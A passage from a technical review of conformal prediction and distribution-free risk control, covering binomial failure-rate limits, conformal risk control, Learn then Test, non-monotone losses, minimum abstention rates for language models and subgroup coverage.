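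Coppola and Mazo dispute both papers and a later one that builds on Lin and Bansal. In a note published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in February 2025, they argue that calibration-conditional conformal prediction cannot estimate a failure rate and that the safety guarantees derived from it are invalid. They recommend traditional binomial intervals instead.

### The example with two runs

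Their argument rests on an example with only two calibration runs. They choose a target level between 2/3 and 1, so m is 1 and the prediction set is {success} unless both runs fail. At a failure rate of E, the chance of at most one failure in two runs is 1 − E², so Vovk's theorem gives confidence E² that the set's error probability is at most E. For E = 0.8, this is 64% confidence that the error probability is at most 80%.

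Suppose the true failure rate is 0.9. In 81% of calibration sets, both runs fail, so the prediction set contains both outcomes and has full coverage. In the other 19%, the prediction set is {success}, which covers only 10% of new runs. The guarantee holds because 81% is more than 64%, but the procedure meets its target only when the prediction set contains both outcomes.

Coppola and Mazo then suppose that one run fails and the other succeeds, which gives the prediction set {success}. It would be wrong to infer from this set, with 64% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.8, because the true rate is 0.9. They conclude that the theorem describes how often prediction sets reach their coverage and does not estimate the failure rate. Their simulations of 50,000 calibration pairs at each of 99 values of E, with true rates just above and just below E, matched their analysis.

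### Turning the prediction sets into an interval

We can test the objection with a short calculation that none of these papers includes. Suppose the engineer reports the interval from 0 to E if at most one run fails, and the interval from 0 to 1 if both fail. Let r be the true failure rate.

If r is at most E, both intervals contain it. If r is above E, only the wider interval contains it, and the engineer reports that one when both runs fail. This happens with probability r², which is greater than E². The reported interval therefore contains r with probability at least E² whatever r is, so it is a valid confidence interval with confidence level E².

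The upper end also agrees with Clopper-Pearson. After one failure in two runs, the exact limit U(1) solves 1 − U² = δ, so setting δ = 1 − E² gives U(1) = E. The table compares the two methods for E = 0.8.

| Failures in two runs | Conformal prediction set | Interval from the set | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {success} | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 1 | {success} | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
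| 2 | {success, failure} | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

An interval read from the prediction set changes with the data, because the set does. Coppola and Mazo are right that a fixed interval from 0 to 0.8, reported whatever happens, is not a confidence interval, but that objection does not apply here. In their example, with one failure and a true failure rate of 0.9, the interval misses the true rate, as every confidence interval does for some calibration sets. At that rate this interval misses for 19% of calibration sets, and a confidence of 64% allows up to 36%. The engineer sometimes reports the whole range, but this is not a defect, since Clopper-Pearson gives the same range after two failures in two runs.

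The conformal interval wastes information. The engineer fixed the allowed number of failures in advance and can only record whether the controller stayed within it, so after two successes the interval still extends to 0.8, although the data support a limit of 0.4.

That is enough for some purposes. With 1,000 runs, a regulator could certify a failure rate of at most 10% only if no more than 84 runs fail. By the calculation in the previous section, a controller with a failure rate above 10% would pass with probability at most 5%. Vincent and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their own tests, which accept an unsafe controller with probability at most δ.

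### Setting the level after counting the failures

Lin and Bansal computed α from the number of collisions instead of fixing it in advance. Coppola and Mazo correctly object that Vovk's theorem does not allow this. For n runs there are n + 1 possible counts. The theorem provides a separate statement for each count, and each statement is false with probability at most δ. An engineer who picks a statement after seeing the data might pick a false one with probability greater than δ. The union bound only limits this probability to (n + 1)δ, which is useless for 1,000 runs at δ = 0.05 because it exceeds 1.

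Because U(j) increases with j, the probability that any of the statements is false is below δ. Let K be the number of runs that fail and r the true failure rate. For each count j, the statement "if at most j runs fail, the failure rate is at most U(j)" is false when K ≤ j and r > U(j). If r ≤ U(0), no statement can be false. Otherwise, let j* be the largest count for which r > U(j). If the statement for some count j is false, then K ≤ j ≤ j*, so the statement for j* is false too. All the possible mistakes therefore lie inside the event K ≤ j*, which has probability below δ because r > U(j*).

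All n + 1 statements therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the engineer can use the one for the observed count. This is the Clopper-Pearson limit, derived from conformal statements. The derivation relies on only one fact about binomial probabilities, that a given low count becomes less likely as the error rate rises. Vovk proves this as a lemma in the same paper.

Vincent and colleagues prove their upper bound on the failure rate with a direct version of this argument. The proof does not use conformal prediction, so the bound does not depend on the remark after it. That remark is correct once the monotonicity step is added. They also tested the bound on a simulated four-legged robot, computing 1,000 separate bounds with δ = 0.2, each from 100 runs. At least 80% of these bounds were above the failure rate they had estimated from 10,000 runs.

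Lin and Bansal's certificate is still valid for the same reason. Their scenario proof needs the same correction, because it applies a result about discarding k samples with k set to the number of runs that happened to fail.

The repair works only because all the statements concern one fixed event, the failure of the controller. In ordinary conformal prediction with continuous scores, each target level has its own threshold, so the statements concern different events and their mistakes are not nested. With two calibration cases and δ = 0.05, for example, the guarantee that uses the higher score as the threshold fails with probability 5%, and so does the one that uses the lower score, but the chance that at least one of them fails is 8.9%. A developer who tries several levels and keeps the one with the most convenient prediction sets therefore needs a correction, such as dividing δ by the number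 of levels.

### Two claims that do not survive

The region and the cars' controller are fixed, so the region's safe share is a fixed, unknown number, although Lin and Bansal state that it follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. The Beta distribution in the previous section described the coverage of a threshold that varies from one calibration set to another. The percentiles of Lin and Bansal's distribution still give correct confidence limits, so the figure of 99.979% is unaffected. Reading it as a 90% probability that this region is at least that safe would require a prior distribution over failure rates.

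They also state a one-level version, in which the probability that a new run is safe is at least (N − k)/(N + 1), where k is again the observed number of failures. This claim is often false. With 30 failures in 1,000 runs, it bounds the failure rate at about 3.1%. If the true rate is 3%, the claim is false whenever fewer than 30 runs fail, which happens about 47% of the time. The monotonicity argument does not fix this, because this version makes no allowance for an unlucky sample. Marginal coverage requires a level chosen before seeing the data, so Coppola and Mazo's objection applies in full.

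Coppola and Mazo are right that Lin and Bansal applied a theorem outside its conditions and misdescribed a fixed number as random. Their broader claim that the safety limits are invalid does not follow. They do not rule out that another formulation of conformal prediction could estimate a failure rate, and the nested statements above are one. Their practical advice is still sound, because an engineer who has counted the failures can compute the binomial limit in one step, and using conformal prediction adds only an argument that is easy to get wrong.

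With either method, selecting among candidates can also make the guarantee less reliable than stated unless it is corrected for the selection. Lin and Bansal search for a large region that is at least 99.99% safe, but they set δ to 10⁻¹⁶, so correcting for a million candidate regions would still leave a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰ that the guarantee fails. Vincent and colleagues compared 20 plans for a simulated robot hand flipping an egg-shaped object, and chose the plan with the lowest upper limit on a high percentile of its cost. The chosen plan's limit held as often as promised only when they corrected for the selection.

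### The mean loss and the next loss

The failure rate is an average over future runs. Holland (2020), in *Making learning more transparent using conformalized performance prediction*, instead applies conformal prediction to the loss that a fitted model will incur on the next case. He uses the model's losses on the calibration set as scores. In the one-sided version, the conformal threshold is then an upper limit on the next loss, with the usual marginal guarantee.

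For the predictor with 30 errors on 1,000 cases, the threshold at α = 0.05 is a loss of 0, so the method predicts that the next answer will be correct. At α = 0.01, the threshold is 1, so the method allows either outcome. Holland presents this as an answer to how confident one can be that a classifier will get a new case right. But the 95% guarantee is marginal, so it does not limit this particular classifier's risk to 5%. A classifier with a risk of 6% makes at most 49 errors on about 8% of calibration sets of this size, and on those sets the method still predicts a correct answer at the 95% level.

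When losses can take many values, the mean loss and a conformal limit on the next loss can differ even more. Suppose a model that predicts hospital stays is exactly right for 95% of patients and wrong by 100 days for the rest, so its mean loss is five days. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the upper limit on the next loss is almost certain to be zero days. That limit is valid, but it would badly mislead a hospital planning its beds for the whole year.

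The two targets also require different assumptions. Vincent and colleagues can bound a percentile of a robot's cost without knowing how large the cost can get, but to bound the average they have to assume a known maximum. Without that maximum, an enormous cost too rare to appear in most samples could raise the average above any limit computed from them.

Holland prefers to predict losses because people can observe them, whereas no one can check whether a risk lies below its bound. He adds that many risk bounds depend on unknown properties of the distribution or are very pessimistic. These complaints are fair for bounds computed from training data, but they apply less to the binomial limit for a fixed predictor, which requires only the number of cases, the number of errors and δ. Observing one loss also reveals very little about the failure rate, because one correct answer is compatible with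 almost any rate.

### The model and the algorithm that produced it

All the guarantees so far concern one fitted model. A researcher who proposes a new learning algorithm usually wants to claim more, namely that the algorithm tends to produce good models on data of this kind. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, separate the two questions. Evaluating a model means estimating R(f) for the f in hand. Evaluating an algorithm A means estimating

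R(A) = E[R(f)]

where the average is over the models f that A would fit to fresh training sets of a given size. They note that papers often treat the questions as interchangeable. An author might write that logistic regression performs well on a problem and support the statement with a held-out test of one fitted model.

The two risks can differ greatly, as they do for the procedure in the first section that yields a bad predictor from one dataset in ten. Testing one of its good predictors on a large held-out set does not reveal that the next training run may produce a predictor that is wrong half the time.

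Luo and Barber prove that the question about the algorithm is much harder to answer. They consider black-box tests, which may run the algorithm on any real or simulated dataset but may not analyse its code. Without assumptions about the data or the algorithm, no such test has much power unless the total number of labelled cases is many times the size of the training set of interest. They also show that a very simple test has nearly the greatest possible power.

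This limit also applies to cross-validation. In the tenfold version, the tester trains ten models, each on a different 90% of the data, and tests each one on the remaining 10%. The full dataset is only about 1.1 times the size of each training set, and any two training sets share most of their cases. Vovk notes that cross-validation gives decent estimates of an error probability averaged over training sets. This is compatible with the impossibility result, because an estimate can be good for commonly used algorithms without being guaranteed for every algorithm.

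Luo and Barber show that the same limit applies even if the algorithm is assumed to be stable, unless the stability is so strong that the fitted models are essentially the same whatever the training set. For full conformal prediction, by contrast, assuming stability is enough to restore the guarantee. Luo and Barber also prove similar limits for comparing two algorithms.

Holland also has a conformal method for algorithms, and the amount of data it needs illustrates the problem. He divides the data into separate training sets of equal size, fits a model to each and tests each model on one fresh case. The resulting losses are exchangeable with the loss the algorithm would incur after training on a new dataset, so the usual rank argument applies. A two-sided 90% interval with a finite upper end requires at least 19 losses. If each model trains on 10,000 cases, the method needs 190,019 labelled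 cases to produce an interval for one future loss.

Testing each model on more cases would measure that model more precisely but would not replace additional training runs. If an algorithm produces a bad model from 10% of training sets, 29 independent runs will all produce good models about 4.7% of the time, however large the test sets are. A hospital that retrains its model every month can avoid this problem by evaluating each new model instead of the algorithm. To calculate the exact limit on each model's risk, it needs perhaps 1,000 fresh labelled cases a month.

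## Controlling risks other than miscoverage

If a test shows that a model's risk is too high, changing a threshold can sometimes lower the risk without replacing the model. Many systems have a threshold that trades one kind of mistake against another. For example, a program that outlines tumours gives each pixel of a scan a probability and marks the pixels above a cutoff. With a lower cutoff, it misses less of the tumour but marks more healthy tissue. A language model can withhold answers with low confidence scores, which stops some false answers and some correct ones. A stricter filter on harmful outputs also blocks more harmless ones.

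Risk control means using calibration data to choose a threshold that keeps the risk below a target level. Split conformal prediction does this for only one loss, miscoverage, which is 1 if the prediction set omits the true label and 0 otherwise. When the task is to outline a tumour, that loss is too crude, because missing one pixel counts as much as missing the whole tumour. The fraction of tumour pixels missed is a more natural loss. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison on photographs that show several objects. Sets calibrated to contain every object in 90% of the photographs were larger than sets calibrated to contain 90% of the objects on average.

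A loss can also reflect how much harm an error does. In another of their examples, leaving a stroke out of the list of possible diagnoses has a loss of 100, and leaving out "normal" has a loss of 0.1. If the model's probabilities were correct, ranking the diagnoses by probability times loss would give the smallest sets that keep the average loss within a given limit. A stroke with a probability of 1% would then rank above "normal" at 90%.

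The threshold setting is λ, and larger values mean more caution. In the tumour example, the program marks every pixel whose tumour probability is at least 1 − λ. R(λ) is the risk at that setting, and R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases. A loss is monotone if more caution never increases it for any case. The fraction of missed tumour pixels is monotone, because marking more pixels cannot make the program miss more of the tumour.

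### A confidence bound at every setting

Bates and colleagues' method, risk-controlling prediction sets, builds on the test-set bound:

1. For each setting λ, compute an upper confidence bound on R(λ) from the calibration losses, at confidence 1 − δ.
2. Start at the most cautious setting and reduce λ for as long as the bound stays below α.
3. Use the last setting that passed.

If the cases are independent and the loss is monotone, the chosen setting has a PAC guarantee that its risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

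Because the risk is monotone in λ, the developer can try many settings on the same data without the usual correction, such as dividing δ by their number. Suppose the risk also changes continuously with λ, and let λ* be the least cautious setting with a risk of exactly α. Every setting with a risk above α is less cautious than λ*, so the developer can reach one only by first passing λ*. This requires the bound at λ* to be below α, and therefore below the true risk. Since λ* does not depend on the calibration data, the bound fails there with probability at most δ, however many settings the developer tries.

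The choice of bound greatly affects how low the empirical risk must be for a setting to pass. With n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a setting passes only if its empirical risk is below about 1.1%. For 0-1 loss, the exact binomial bound allows 38 errors, or 3.8%, because if the true risk were 5%, the chance of 38 or fewer errors would be 4.3%, which is below δ. The chance of 39 or fewer would be 6.0%. At the same α and δ, a setting with no losses needs at least 600 calibration cases to pass with Hoeffding's bound and 59 with the exact one.

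Bates and colleagues present the simple Hoeffding version only as an illustration. For losses between 0 and 1, they combine a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality with Bentkus's inequality. The latter limits the probability of a low average loss to at most e (about 2.72) times that of the corresponding binomial count. In the worked example, the combined bound allows an empirical risk of up to 3.5%.

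For losses that can take values other than 0 and 1, they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is tighter when the losses vary little. The bound is based on a hypothetical gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that each successive loss will be lower than a proposed risk R. If R is the true risk, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The developer can therefore rule out any R at which the gambler's wealth would have reached 1/δ.

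In their medical experiment, Bates and colleagues pooled 1,781 images of polyps (growths in the gut) and used 1,000 for calibration in each random split. The loss was the fraction of each polyp's pixels that were missed, averaged over the polyps in an image, so missing a small polyp entirely still counted heavily. With α = δ = 0.1, the method kept the risk at the desired level, and the marked areas were on average about as large as the polyps. Based on simulations, they suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for a target of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. With fewer cases the guarantee still holds, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

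### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave up the confidence statement in exchange for a much smaller margin. If no loss exceeds B, the developer chooses the smallest λ for which

(n · R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. As in split conformal prediction, the average is over the calibration set and the new case, so this is a one-level guarantee. The guarantee requires exchangeable cases, a monotone loss and a most cautious setting at which no case's loss exceeds α. In the tumour example, marking every pixel meets the last condition.

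The proof compares the developer's setting with a reference setting, the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Finding the reference setting requires the new case's losses. The developer doesn't know them and assumes the worst possible loss, B, so the developer's setting is at least as cautious and, by monotonicity, its loss on the new case is no higher. The reference setting depends only on the n + 1 cases as a group, not on which of them is new. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at the reference setting equals the group's average, which is at most α.

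In the worked example with B = 1, the formula allows an empirical risk of up to 4.905%, since (49.05 + 1)/1,001 = 0.05. For 0-1 loss, this means at most 49 errors in 1,000.

| Rule (n = 1,000, α = 0.05, δ = 0.05) | What it guarantees | Largest accepted empirical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss at most 5% | 4.9% |
| Exact binomial bound, 0-1 loss only | Risk at most 5%, with 95% confidence | 3.8% |
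| Hoeffding-Bentkus bound | Risk at most 5%, with 95% confidence | 3.5% |
| Simple Hoeffding bound | Risk at most 5%, with 95% confidence | 1.1% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the method is not overly cautious. If the cases are independent and the losses do not jump at predictable settings, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). In the worked example, the expected loss lies between 4.8% and 5%.

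Rare but very serious errors require more calibration data. If missing a stroke counts as a loss of 100 and the target is an average loss of 0.05 per patient, B/(n + 1) alone exceeds the target until the hospital has 1,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the hospital must use the most cautious setting, even if every calibration loss is zero.

Their main medical experiment used the same pooled polyp data. The loss was the fraction of polyp pixels missed in an image. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a target of 10%, tested on the other 781 and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 9.87%, within the predicted range of 9.8% to 10%, and the standard deviation across splits was 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the test loss exceeded 10% in about 45% of splits. Part of the variation between splits comes from the limited number of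 test images rather than from the choice of threshold.

### When the expectation is enough

Like marginal coverage, a guarantee on the expected loss suits someone who is concerned with the total loss over many separate calibrations, such as a company that calibrates a photo-labelling system for each of 500 customers. It is not enough for a hospital that calibrates once and must keep its own miss rate below 5%.

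For 0-1 loss with continuous scores and a target risk of 5%, the conformal rule allows 49 errors in 1,000 calibration cases. The true risk then exceeds 5% for about 48% of calibration sets, but it is at most 6.2% for 95% of them. With only 50 cases, the rule allows one error and the 95% limit is 9.1%.

Both methods control an average over patients, so they guarantee little about the worst cases. An average loss of 5% could mean that the program misses 5% of every tumour, or that it misses one tumour in 20 completely. A hospital that cares about the difference can change the loss, for example to 1 if the program misses more than a fifth of the tumour and 0 otherwise. This loss is still monotone, so a target of 5% limits the share of patients for whom the program misses more than a fifth. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this approach to control quantiles of a loss. The guarantee is still an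 average over all patients, and protecting particular groups would require a separate error budget for each.

### Equivalence with split conformal prediction

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022), an Oxford master's thesis, shows that for miscoverage the two methods produce the same prediction sets as split conformal prediction, provided all three are set up to give the same kind of guarantee. The two methods have different proofs, and neither closely resembles the rank rule of split conformal prediction.

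When the loss is miscoverage, conformal risk control reduces to the usual rule for marginal coverage. A calibration case has a loss of 1 if its true label scores above the threshold λ and 0 otherwise, so n · R̂(λ) is the number of scores above λ. The formula requires that number plus 1 to be at most α(n + 1), which puts the threshold at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest score. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.05, both rules set the threshold at the 951st smallest score.

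For a two-level guarantee, the counterpart is split conformal prediction with a stricter rank. The exact binomial bound allows 38 calibration scores above the threshold, which gives rank 962, the same rank as Vovk's binomial formula. The simple Hoeffding bound allows only 11 and gives rank 989, so the match depends on using the exact calculation.

For miscoverage, the choice between conformal prediction and risk-controlling prediction sets is a choice between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds with a stated confidence. The newer methods add something only for losses other than miscoverage.

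### Losses that are not monotone

Many useful losses are not monotone, so a more cautious cutoff can increase them. Suppose a detector gives three objects in a photograph scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the first is a false detection. If it reports the objects that score above a cutoff, a third of its reports are false at a cutoff of 0.65, half at 0.75 and all at 0.85. Similarly, if a language model answers only some questions, its error rate on those can rise when a stricter cutoff mainly removes correct answers.

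The proof of conformal risk control does not hold when a more cautious setting can have a higher loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example where the method fails almost completely. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) reworks this example to show how the failure depends on the number of settings.

Suppose the most cautious setting never makes an error, and every other setting has a risk of 20%, with errors independent across settings. The target risk is 10%. With 100 calibration cases, a setting passes if it makes at most nine errors, and a setting with a risk of 20% has about a 0.23% chance of passing. If there are 1,000 unsafe settings, the chance that at least one passes is 90%, and the expected loss on a new case is 18%. With 100 unsafe settings, that chance is 21% and the expected loss is 4.2%, which meets the target. With 1,000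 calibration cases, even a group of 1,000 unsafe settings will almost never include one that passes.

This is the same problem as choosing, from many models, one that did well on a test set by luck. In the original version of the example, the settings have risks close to the maximum loss B, and with enough of them the expected loss can be made arbitrarily close to B. The danger is smaller in a real system because neighbouring thresholds, like variants of one model, mostly fail on the same cases.

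One repair is to replace each case's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any more cautious setting. The new loss is monotone and never lower than the original, so conformal risk control is valid when it uses the new loss. But the method may then have to choose a very cautious setting. In the photograph above, the new loss is 100% at every cutoff up to 0.85, because the strictest of the three cutoffs leaves only a false report. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this repair is useful only for losses that are close to monotone.

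### Testing each threshold as a hypothesis

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, avoid monotonicity by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its risk is above α.
3. Compute a p-value, which is small if the observed losses would be unusually low for a risk of α.
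4. Apply a multiple-testing procedure that limits the chance of any false rejection to δ.

The developer may use any setting whose null hypothesis is rejected. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these settings have a risk of at most α. The developer can therefore pick the one that detects the most objects on the same calibration data, without a further correction. If no hypothesis is rejected, the method returns no setting. The cases must be independent, but the loss can vary with the setting in any way.

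The simplest procedure in step 4 is the Bonferroni correction. With 100 settings and δ = 0.05, a setting passes if its p-value is at most 0.0005. For 0-1 loss, n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, this means a setting can make at most 28 errors (2.8%), compared with 38 if only one setting were tested.

Fixed sequence testing usually does better. The developer orders the settings in advance, typically from most to least promising, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The developer can certify an unsafe setting only after certifying the earliest unsafe one in the sequence, which has probability at most δ. With a monotone loss and an order from most to least cautious, this is the procedure of Bates and colleagues. Any order chosen in advance is valid, but one poor setting near the start ends the search. A developer can guard against this by starting at several points and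 dividing δ among them. With 20 starting points, a setting in the example can make at most 31 errors and still pass.

Angelopoulos and colleagues apply fixed sequence testing to a classifier that lists the objects in an image. They require that, on average, at most 10% of the listed objects be absent from the image. Across their experiments, fixed sequence testing certified useful settings much more often than the Bonferroni correction did. The framework can also handle several thresholds and control several risks at once. For an object detector, they provide simultaneous guarantees on how well its outlines match the real objects, how many objects it finds and how often its sets of labels contain the right one.

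### What the 2026 theory recovers

Aldirawi and colleagues ask how far conformal risk control can be trusted if the developer uses it unchanged on a loss that is not monotone. They assume independent cases and a list of m settings fixed in advance. They also relax the condition on the last setting, whose loss need only be at most α on average rather than for every case. The expected loss is then at most α + D, where

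D = B · √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + B / ( 2√( 2n · ln(2m) ) )

The first term resembles the finite-class bound, with the number of settings in place of the number of predictors, and the proof uses the same two tools.

To restore a true limit of α, the developer runs the method with a target of α − D. In the worked example with 100 settings, D is 5.6 percentage points, which exceeds the 5% target, so no adjusted target exists. The adjustment becomes possible at about 1,270 calibration cases. The adjusted target is 2.5% with 5,000 cases and 3.2% with 10,000.

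Aldirawi and colleagues prove that an excess of order √(ln(m)/n) is unavoidable for conformal risk control on such losses. This does not rule out better methods, and Learn then Test is one for 0-1 loss. Suppose the developer uses it with a target of 4%, δ = 0.01 and a Bonferroni correction for 100 settings, and falls back on a setting known to be safe if none passes. The expected loss is then at most 4% + 1% = 5%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the exact binomial calculation accepts settings with up to 18 errors, or 1.8%. That is strict, but the adjusted conformal rule accepts no setting at this sample size. The difference arises mainly because the adjusted rule uses Hoeffding's inequality. Aldirawi and colleagues also derive versions that account for the variance of the losses.

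The result is mainly useful for showing when the problem is small. With 50,000 calibration cases and 100 settings, the excess is at most 0.8 percentage points, which may be acceptable for a target of 20%.

### How much a language model must refuse

No choice of threshold can make a weak model both reliable and willing to answer everything. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least a model must refuse. Let μ be the base risk, the average loss if the model answers every question. Let M be the highest possible loss and α the target for the average loss on the questions it does answer. If μ is above α, the model must refuse at least a share

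(μ − α) / (M − α)

of all questions.

If the model answers a share p of the questions, the answered ones contribute at most α · p to the base risk, and the refused ones contribute at most M · (1 − p). So μ ≤ α · p + M · (1 − p), and solving for 1 − p gives the formula.

With a base risk of 0.3, a target of 0.1 and M = 1, the model must refuse at least 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of questions. Suppose it gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a perfect confidence score ranks all the wrong answers last. Refusing 223 of them leaves 77 errors in 777 answers, which is 9.9%. With a useless score, the model would refuse questions at random and still get about 30% of the rest wrong, so it could meet the target only by refusing everything. Real scores fall between these two cases.

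The minimum refusal rate is higher when the maximum loss M is lower, because each refusal removes less loss. If M were 0.5 in this example, the model would have to refuse at least half of the questions. This makes no difference in Kotte's data, because every dataset whose base risk exceeds the target includes complete failures, so M is 1.

Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The table shows averages over the five smaller models for some of the datasets, with a target of 10%.

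| Task | Base risk | Minimum share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields into a structured format | 3.3% | 0% |
| Humanities exam questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Search-engine questions (Natural Questions) | 80.4% | 78.2% |

On the CoNLL task, the minimum fell from 35.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 15.6% for the 72-billion one. These models are fairly small, and some were released in 2024, so the figures do not describe the strongest current systems. The formula applies to any model and any method of choosing what to refuse, however large the calibration set.

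Kotte describes the algebra as elementary and presents the result as a check to run before calibration. A developer who finds 300 errors in 1,000 held-out answers can be 95% confident, by Hoeffding's inequality, that the base risk is at least 26.1%. At a target of 10%, the model will therefore have to refuse at least 18% of questions. If that is unacceptable, the developer can skip calibration and look for a better model or a looser target. The developer must estimate the base risk on questions like those the model will receive in use. Thresholds that Kotte carried over from one dataset to another missed the target in 14 of 16 cases.

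Calibration can fail even when the check passes. Kotte ran fixed sequence tests with δ = 0.1 across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. He calls the method conformal risk control, but its guarantee is two-level. At strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 cases, a bound that uses the variance of the losses did so in 72, and a betting bound did so in 80. Sharper bounds helped, but on most tasks the main obstacle was a base risk far above the target.

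The minimum share refused also depends on which error rate the target limits. Kotte limits the error rate among the answers given. Others limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, counting a refusal as no loss. That loss is monotone, because refusing more questions can only remove wrong answers, so ordinary conformal risk control applies. By the same argument as before, the minimum becomes (μ − α)/M, or 20% instead of 22% in the example.

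*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) controls the share of problems to which a model submits a wrong answer, for models that must solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens. Its confidence score averages over the least probable 10% of tokens in the model's written answer and needs no extra runs of the model. On a set of hard problems, an 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens submitted wrong answers to 30.3% of problems. Calibrating it to a target of 6.5% reduced this to 5.8%.

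However, the calibrated model submitted correct answers to only about 16.6% of the problems. It therefore answered about 22% of them, and about 26% of those answers were wrong. Chen and Li state clearly that their guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all problems rather than of submitted answers. A user who sees only the answers and takes "at most 6.5% wrong" to describe them would underestimate the error rate by a factor of four.

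## Coverage for subgroups and individual inputs

Chen and Li's calibrated model met its target over all problems, although about a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong. The error rate within any group of cases can exceed the target in this way, because the guarantees described so far limit only an average. In a more extreme version of the earlier split between routine and complicated patients, 90% of a hospital's patients are routine cases with 94.4% coverage and 10% are complicated cases with 50% coverage. Overall coverage is still 0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 90%, but the prediction sets for complicated patients omit the disease half the time.

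### How much an average can hide

If a group makes up a share p of all cases, it contributes p times its own risk to the overall risk. An overall risk of at most α therefore guarantees only that the group's risk is at most α/p, and the group can reach that limit if all the errors fall in it. With α = 0.1, the risk can be 50% in a group that makes up a fifth of cases and 100% in one that makes up a tenth.

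*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. Vovk describes a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both men and women could object to calling its error probability 5%.

Test-set and PAC bounds on the average risk also allow a much higher risk in a small group. For the predictor with 30 errors in 1,000 cases, the 95% limit on the risk is 4.1%. A group with 5% of the cases could then have a risk of up to 0.041/0.05 = 82%. But a developer with a test set can count the errors in each group. If 50 of the 1,000 cases belong to the group and account for 15 of the errors, the group's empirical risk is 30% and the exact limit is about 42%. Limits for several groups, chosen in advance, need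 the Bonferroni correction.

### Why exact coverage for every input is impossible

A doctor would ideally like 90% coverage among patients with exactly the same record as the one in the room. In symbols, every distribution and almost every input x should satisfy

Pr( Y ∈ C(x) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α

Vovk proved, adapting a result of Lei and Wasserman, that no useful method can guarantee coverage of 1 − α at every individual input if the inputs vary continuously, as exact blood measurements do. If the label is a number, the prediction set must have infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input. If there are finitely many labels, the set must include each one, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α. With ten labels and α = 0.1, the average set contains at least nine, which is no better than ignoring the data and returning all ten labels 90% of the time.

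The proof compares two distributions that cannot be distinguished using the data. Suppose a method predicts hospital stays, and more than a fraction α of the time it returns intervals shorter than ten days for patients in some region of the input space. If we shrink the region until it contains only one patient in a million, a calibration set of 1,000 patients has a 99.9% chance of including nobody from it.

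A second hospital might differ only inside the region, with stays there spread over so wide a range that a ten-day interval covers almost none of it. The two hospitals' calibration data nearly always look alike, so the method returns short intervals just as often at the second hospital, where they almost always miss. This pushes the method's error probability in the region above α, which breaks the guarantee. To keep the guarantee at the second hospital, the method must avoid short intervals at the first one too. The same argument works for any interval length.

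The theorem does not apply to inputs that occur with positive probability. If the input is only a patient's blood group and sex, the hospital can calibrate on patients who share both. Exact input-conditional coverage is also possible under stronger assumptions, such as a linear model with normal errors. If the distribution changes smoothly with the input, some methods approach exact coverage as the sample grows. The theorem shows only that nobody can guarantee even coverage for all distributions, so a particular method may still have even coverage on real data.

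Guaranteeing coverage in every group still requires very wide intervals, even when very small groups are excluded. Barber and colleagues consider methods that guarantee coverage of 1 − α in every group above some minimum share of the population. An ordinary conformal method can do this with a much stricter target. For 95% coverage in every group with at least 10% of patients, a target error rate of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 is enough, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can produce substantially shorter intervals on average. The intervals must be this wide because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of dissimilar patients. They show that narrower intervals are possible if the guarantee covers only a restricted family of groups, such as patients within some distance of a given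 point. How much narrower depends on the family's VC dimension.

### Separate thresholds for groups and labels

If the groups do not overlap, the simplest method is to run split conformal prediction separately in each. The rank argument then applies within each group, so each has its own marginal guarantee.

The same method works for labels, even though the new case's label is unknown. The developer computes a separate threshold for each label from the calibration cases with that label, then compares each candidate label's score with its own threshold. A spam filter can use this to set different target error rates for the two kinds of mistake, since losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting spam through.

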